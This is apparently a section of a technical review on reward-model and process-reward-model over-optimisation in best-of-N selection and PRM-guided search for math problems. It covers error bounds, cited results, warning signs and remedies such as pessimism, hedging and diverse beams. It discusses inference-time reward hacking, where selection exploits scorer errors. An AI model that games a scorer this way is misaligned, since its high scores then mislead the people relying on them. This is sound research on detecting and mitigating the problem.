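Whole-answer reward models show the same pattern. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and ran best-of-N on random subsets. On GSM8K, with the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model OASST, accuracy first rose with N and then declined, while the reward model's score stayed high. With 8,192 candidates, selection by OASST made Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate than with no selection. A stronger seven-billion-parameter reward model improved accuracy by 13.1% with the same number of candidates.

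Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a similar decline when the OASST reward model chose among GSM8K solutions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. It also rose and then fell with two other reward models. Errors in a reward model's training labels can make the decline start with fewer candidates. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found that best-of-N got worse beyond 16 candidates when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

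Huang and colleagues explain the decline with a bound on the error. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N samples, so it returns any given response at most N times as often as the base model would. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples is ε, its average error on the selected responses is therefore at most ε√N. For ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.10 with 4 candidates and 0.40 with 64. A larger N also makes a good response more likely to be among the samples, so the best N balances the two effects. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors.

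Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how true quality changes as selection by score gets stronger. Best-of-N gives a solution at percentile u of the scores a weight of N·u^(N−1), so raising N shifts the choice towards the top percentiles. They conclude that average true quality changes direction at most once as N increases, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

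Their theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose accuracy is 20% in the bottom half of the scores, 90% in the next 40%, 10% in the next 9.9%, and 100% in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N accuracy then rises to 60% at N = 3, falls to 16% at N = 64 and rises again to 67% at N = 1,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N when accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls as the score percentile increases, as in the example with the 2% of misleading solutions.

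All these results concern reward models that score a complete response. OASST was trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies, so it scores mathematics poorly, and results from it probably overstate the risk of over-optimising a PRM trained on step labels. For example, Cheng and colleagues' PRM still beat majority voting when it was used to select from 1,024 answers.

### Over-optimisation during a step-by-step search

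In 2024, Snell and colleagues reported early signs of over-optimisation in PRM-guided search. On competition mathematics, beam search beat best-of-N with a small budget, but its advantage disappeared as the budget grew, and on the easiest questions accuracy fell. Some solutions ended with repetitive steps that added no information, and others were only one or two steps long.

Dalal and colleagues calculated how many candidates a search can usefully compare at each step. In their model, one candidate is correct and the other n − 1 are wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and the scorer adds a random error with standard deviation σ to every candidate. The highest error among the wrong candidates averages about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This exceeds Δ once the number of candidates passes

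n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit on the number of candidates depends strongly on the scorer's quality. It is about 3 when Δ equals σ, 8 when Δ is twice σ, and 91 when Δ is three times σ. In a search where a beam of width k compares k² candidates, a limit of 16 would allow a width of 4.

The formula is less useful as an exact limit. It marks the point where the best wrong candidate is likely to outscore the correct one, but search may still do better than a random choice there. It also assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the system samples. A larger sample usually contains more correct candidates, and random errors raise their highest score too.

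Dalal and colleagues found that accuracy declined when likelihood guided the search, but not when the PRM did. On high-school biology questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 63.0% with a single sample to 59.7% with a beam of four guided by perplexity. In the 25 questions they examined that only the single sample got right, the wrong solutions chosen by the search consistently had better perplexity scores. With the PRM, all three language models were most accurate at a width of four, although Mistral dipped at three. Four was the largest width tested, so it is unknown whether a wider beam would lower accuracy with that PRM.

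*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses PRM-guided search and calls a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. A search that keeps only one partial solution fails when a non-viable one outscores every viable one. Suppose there are 16 candidates, and the viable ones are better by one standard deviation of the PRM's error. If two are viable, the paper's formula gives a failure probability of at least 30% for that step. If only one is viable, the minimum rises to 49%. Keeping four partial solutions instead of one lowers the 49% minimum to about 23%.

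The search therefore relies most on the PRM when the base model is weak, which is also when the PRM is most likely to mislead it. These errors accumulate over a long solution, as they do in stepwise sampling. Joo and Klabjan also cite Cinquin and colleagues (2025), who found that PRM-guided tree search could do worse than best-of-N. The gap was larger for deeper searches and unfamiliar problems.

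### Signs to monitor

The clearest sign is a PRM score that rises while checked accuracy does not. A designer can test for this by drawing subsets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored candidates, selecting a solution from each, and plotting the average PRM score and accuracy of the selected solutions against subset size. The same quantities can be plotted against λ. The plot should include only selected solutions, since an average over all samples can hide errors among the highest-scoring ones. In the example with 2% misleading solutions, suppose correct solutions score 0.90 and misleading ones 0.95. Then 96% of all samples scoring at least 0.90 are correct, but only 27% of the solutions selected from 64 candidates are correct, even though almost all of them score at least 0.90.

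Several other signs don't require known answers:

- **Falling likelihood.** The selected solution trails the likeliest candidate by more and more nats as λ or N rises. Some loss is normal, because the bonus trades likelihood for step scores. It is a warning when the loss keeps growing but accuracy on checked problems has levelled off.
- **Unusual steps.** The selected solutions have more steps than the average candidate, or repeat earlier steps in slightly different words. A summed score already pulls towards more steps, so the program should compare step counts at several weights, including zero. Very short solutions are also suspicious if the aggregation rule favours them.
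- **Disagreement with a second scorer.** The first PRM's average score for the selected solutions keeps rising, while a separately trained scorer's average stays flat or falls.
- **Small margins.** The top two candidates have nearly equal scores. In the biology test by Dalal and colleagues, 44.3% of 2,770 selections had a margin below 0.1. In one of them, the search rejected the correct path by a margin of 0.009.

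Each of these signs can have a harmless cause. Hard problems need more steps, and two correct solutions may have nearly equal scores. A designer who sees one of these signs should check the answers to a sample of the affected problems before changing the system.

### Likelihood as a restraint

The log-likelihood in the combined score limits how far the PRM can move the choice. When a system reranks finished solutions, the selected one can trail the likeliest one by at most

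λ × (its lead in summed step scores)

nats. With a lead of two points, it can trail by at most 1 nat at λ = 0.5 and by at most 20 nats at λ = 10. This restraint costs almost nothing.

Lowering the bonus weight works only if the solutions that the PRM overrates are less probable under the base model than the correct ones. Suppose a misleading solution trails a correct one by 2 nats of log-likelihood but leads by one point of step score. Any weight below 2 then selects the correct solution. If the two are equally probable, the step score alone decides their order, so any positive weight selects the misleading one. *GARDO* (2025) makes this point about image generators, which face the same trade-off between reward and probability.

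Many mathematical mistakes are fluent, so the likelihood term may not penalise them. In the egg problem, it favours the wrong solution A. It may also fail to prevent repeated steps, because language models often assign high probability to repeated text. If repeating a step lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.4 nats and earns a process-reward score of 0.9, any bonus weight above about 0.44 makes the repetition raise the combined score.

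In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) added a KL penalty to the reward in best-of-N sampling with whole-answer reward models. In most cases it did no better than ordinary best-of-N. This is discouraging for likelihood as a remedy, because the penalty is a likelihood term. For a rule that always returns a particular response, the KL divergence from the base model is the negative log-likelihood of that response.

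One reason may be that likelihood is a poor measure of how typical a response is. For a question about Broadway actors, the negative log-likelihoods of 128 sampled responses ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats, probably in large part because the responses differed in length. "I will" and "I'll" also count as entirely different outputs when likelihood is computed, although they mean the same thing.

Jinnai and colleagues had more success with a term based on similarity. Their method, MBR-BoN, selects the response with the highest value of

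reward + β · (average similarity to all the sampled responses)

The method calculates the similarity between responses from sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. With up to 128 sampled chatbot replies, it scored higher than plain best-of-N on a stronger reward model in most settings. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and the data, but about ten development examples were enough to find a good value. The main drawback is having to compare every pair of responses, which means 8,128 comparisons for 128 samples.

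Jinnai and colleagues did not test the formula on mathematics, but it can be adapted simply. If two solutions have a similarity of 1 when their final answers match and 0 otherwise, a solution's average similarity is its answer's share of the vote, and the rule adds this share as a bonus to the PRM score. This would make a fluent mistake less likely to be chosen if it leads to an uncommon answer, but more likely if most samples share it.

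Experiments with step-by-step search are more favourable to likelihood. Both Khalifa and colleagues and George and colleagues found that combining likelihood with the scorer worked better than using the scorer alone. Likelihood is therefore worth keeping as a tunable term, but it can't be the only protection against over-optimisation.

### Pessimism about high scores

Another remedy is to be more cautious about high scores that may be wrong. Huang and colleagues do this by changing how strongly a high reward increases a solution's probability. The tilted distribution multiplies the base model's probability by exp(r/β). Their method instead multiplies it by

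max(0, (r − c)/β)

where c is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line instead of exponentially, so a single overrated solution gains much less.

For example, suppose 99% of the base model's solutions have a reward of 0.5 and 1% wrongly receive a reward of 1.0. At β = 0.1, which corresponds to λ = 10, the tilted distribution gives the overrated solutions 60% of the probability. The straight-line multiplier, whose cut-off here is 0.405, gives them 6%. It also limits the benefit when a rare high score is deserved.

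The method samples N responses, calculates the cut-off from their rewards, and then accepts each response with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, increasing N can't push performance below a guaranteed level. They also show that the exponential form can fail to reach the best possible guarantee whatever its weight.

The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy compared with no selection. Both methods had a budget of 8,192 responses, and the pessimistic method used its best β.

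| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism prevented the loss of accuracy with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. In the other cases it usually made little difference, and the margins of error on MATH were about four points. Using the best β for each comparison also favours the pessimistic method somewhat.

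Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from each individual score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from ordinary responses by the base model. The network's predictions tend to be worse for unusual responses, so a large prediction error is a sign that the reward model may be unreliable there. The selection rule is

reward − λ · (prediction error)

where λ is the weight on the penalty, not the PRM bonus. The training needs problems but no answer labels. At selection time, the penalty costs about as much as another reward-model evaluation.

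The network was trained only on GSM8K problems, and the same penalty was used on two other benchmarks. The table shows peak accuracy and accuracy at 512 candidates.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

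Combining the reward with the penalty worked best on GSM8K, with a decline of 1.5 points instead of 7.7. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better. The penalty needed a fairly high weight. In a separate GSM8K test, where the weight ranged from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone), accuracy with 512 candidates was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8.

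Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, OASST ranked a wrong, long-winded solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, although it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it down to 996th. The MATH-500 accuracies also look low for this base model, since Evans and colleagues measured 27.4% for it with greedy decoding. Some of the failures may therefore come from answers the grading program couldn't read rather than from faulty reasoning.

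These experiments did not combine either method with a sum of PRM step scores. A designer could train the same kind of predictor on a PRM's internal features, but would have to set a second weight. The penalty might also reject a correct solution because its approach is unusual, which matters most on problems the base model rarely solves.

### Hedging and limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to reduce the selection pressure by sampling fewer candidates or narrowing the beam. This saves computation but can also exclude correct solutions. In the example with 2% misleading solutions, accuracy peaks at 88% with five candidates. On a harder problem that the base model rarely solves, five candidates would usually include no correct solution, so a limit that suits one problem can be much too low for another.

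HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, finds the limit from labelled examples. It works as follows:

1. Collect responses with both a reward-model score and a measure of true quality.
2. Replace each score with its percentile among the base model's responses.
3. Calculate how average true quality would change with a slightly larger N.
4. Return the N at which this change is zero.

In the same example, the bottom 48% of scores belong to wrong solutions, the next 50% to correct ones and the top 2% to misleading ones. Solving HedgeTune's equation gives N = 5.03, which rounds to five.

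HedgeTune can also set the weight λ for soft best-of-N, the randomised version of best-of-N. It looks for the λ at which score percentile and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected responses. If the scorer is misleading throughout, the best λ is zero. Because the method uses percentiles, its λ can't be transferred directly to the combined score.

Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on chatbot replies from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The scorers had 44 million parameters, and a larger reward model supplied the "true" quality. When 25% of the scorers' training labels were wrong, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak quality without declining afterwards. In an artificial test, they made the score misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Hedging raised the average true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 candidates.

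The main drawback is the need for true-quality labels. In mathematics, these can be known final answers. A designer who already has problems with known answers can achieve the same purpose by using the exact sweep to set λ for the combined score and repeating it for several values of N. Neither method sets a separate limit for each problem.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a regularised version of best-of-N whose guaranteed performance doesn't decline as N grows. The guarantee is for win rate, which is how often the selected response beats another one, so it doesn't directly imply higher accuracy in mathematics.

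For step-by-step search, Joo and Klabjan keep the number of partial solutions the same but make them more varied. If the PRM overrates one solution, it will probably overrate similar ones too, and an ordinary beam may fill up with them. Their method chooses a set of partial solutions with the highest value of

(sum of their PRM scores) − B · √(sum of the similarities between all pairs, including each solution with itself)

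where B is a weight. Suppose the search can keep two of three partial solutions. Two are almost identical and score 0.90 and 0.89, and a very different one scores 0.85. At B = 0.1, the similar pair gets 1.79 − 0.20 = 1.59. The best-scoring varied pair gets 1.75 − 0.14 = 1.61, so the search keeps that one.

This method improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the competing methods in 14 of 16 settings. It needs no further training, but it has to compare the candidates' internal representations at every pruning step. It doesn't help when the PRM makes the same mistake about very different solutions. Joo and Klabjan change only how the search uses PRM scores, so the effect of adding log-likelihood to their rule is unknown.

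### Separating the selector from the judge

A high PRM score is weak evidence that a solution's reasoning is sound if the system used the same PRM to choose that solution, because the search favours high scores. If the search nearly always finds a solution that scores above 0.90, whether or not its reasoning is correct, the score can't be used to tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

A second scorer can provide better evidence if its errors are independent of the first scorer's. In the first example, the solution selected from 64 candidates has an average PRM score of 3.31 but a true quality of 1.66. A second PRM with independent errors would score it 1.66 on average. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first PRM's, it would still overrate the solution, at 2.49 on average. Two PRMs trained from the same language model or on the same labels are likely to share some errors.

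Designers also have to keep the second scorer out of selection. If a designer tries many weights and keeps the one whose outputs the second scorer rates highest, that scorer's errors also influence the choice.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that ordinary PRM benchmarks don't directly examine how a PRM behaves when someone constructs solutions to raise its score. The paper's tests change a solution in a way that verifiably affects its correctness, then check whether the PRM's total score goes up.

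Checking final answers against known ones doesn't depend on the PRM, but it doesn't show that every step is valid. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B missed the flaw in almost half of the ProcessBench solutions that reached a right answer through a flawed step, so a search guided by it could select such solutions and still score well on final answers. To find out whether the bonus improves reasoning, people who can't see the PRM scores should check the steps of a random sample of selected solutions, including some chosen at λ = 0 for comparison. For formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean can check the steps instead.
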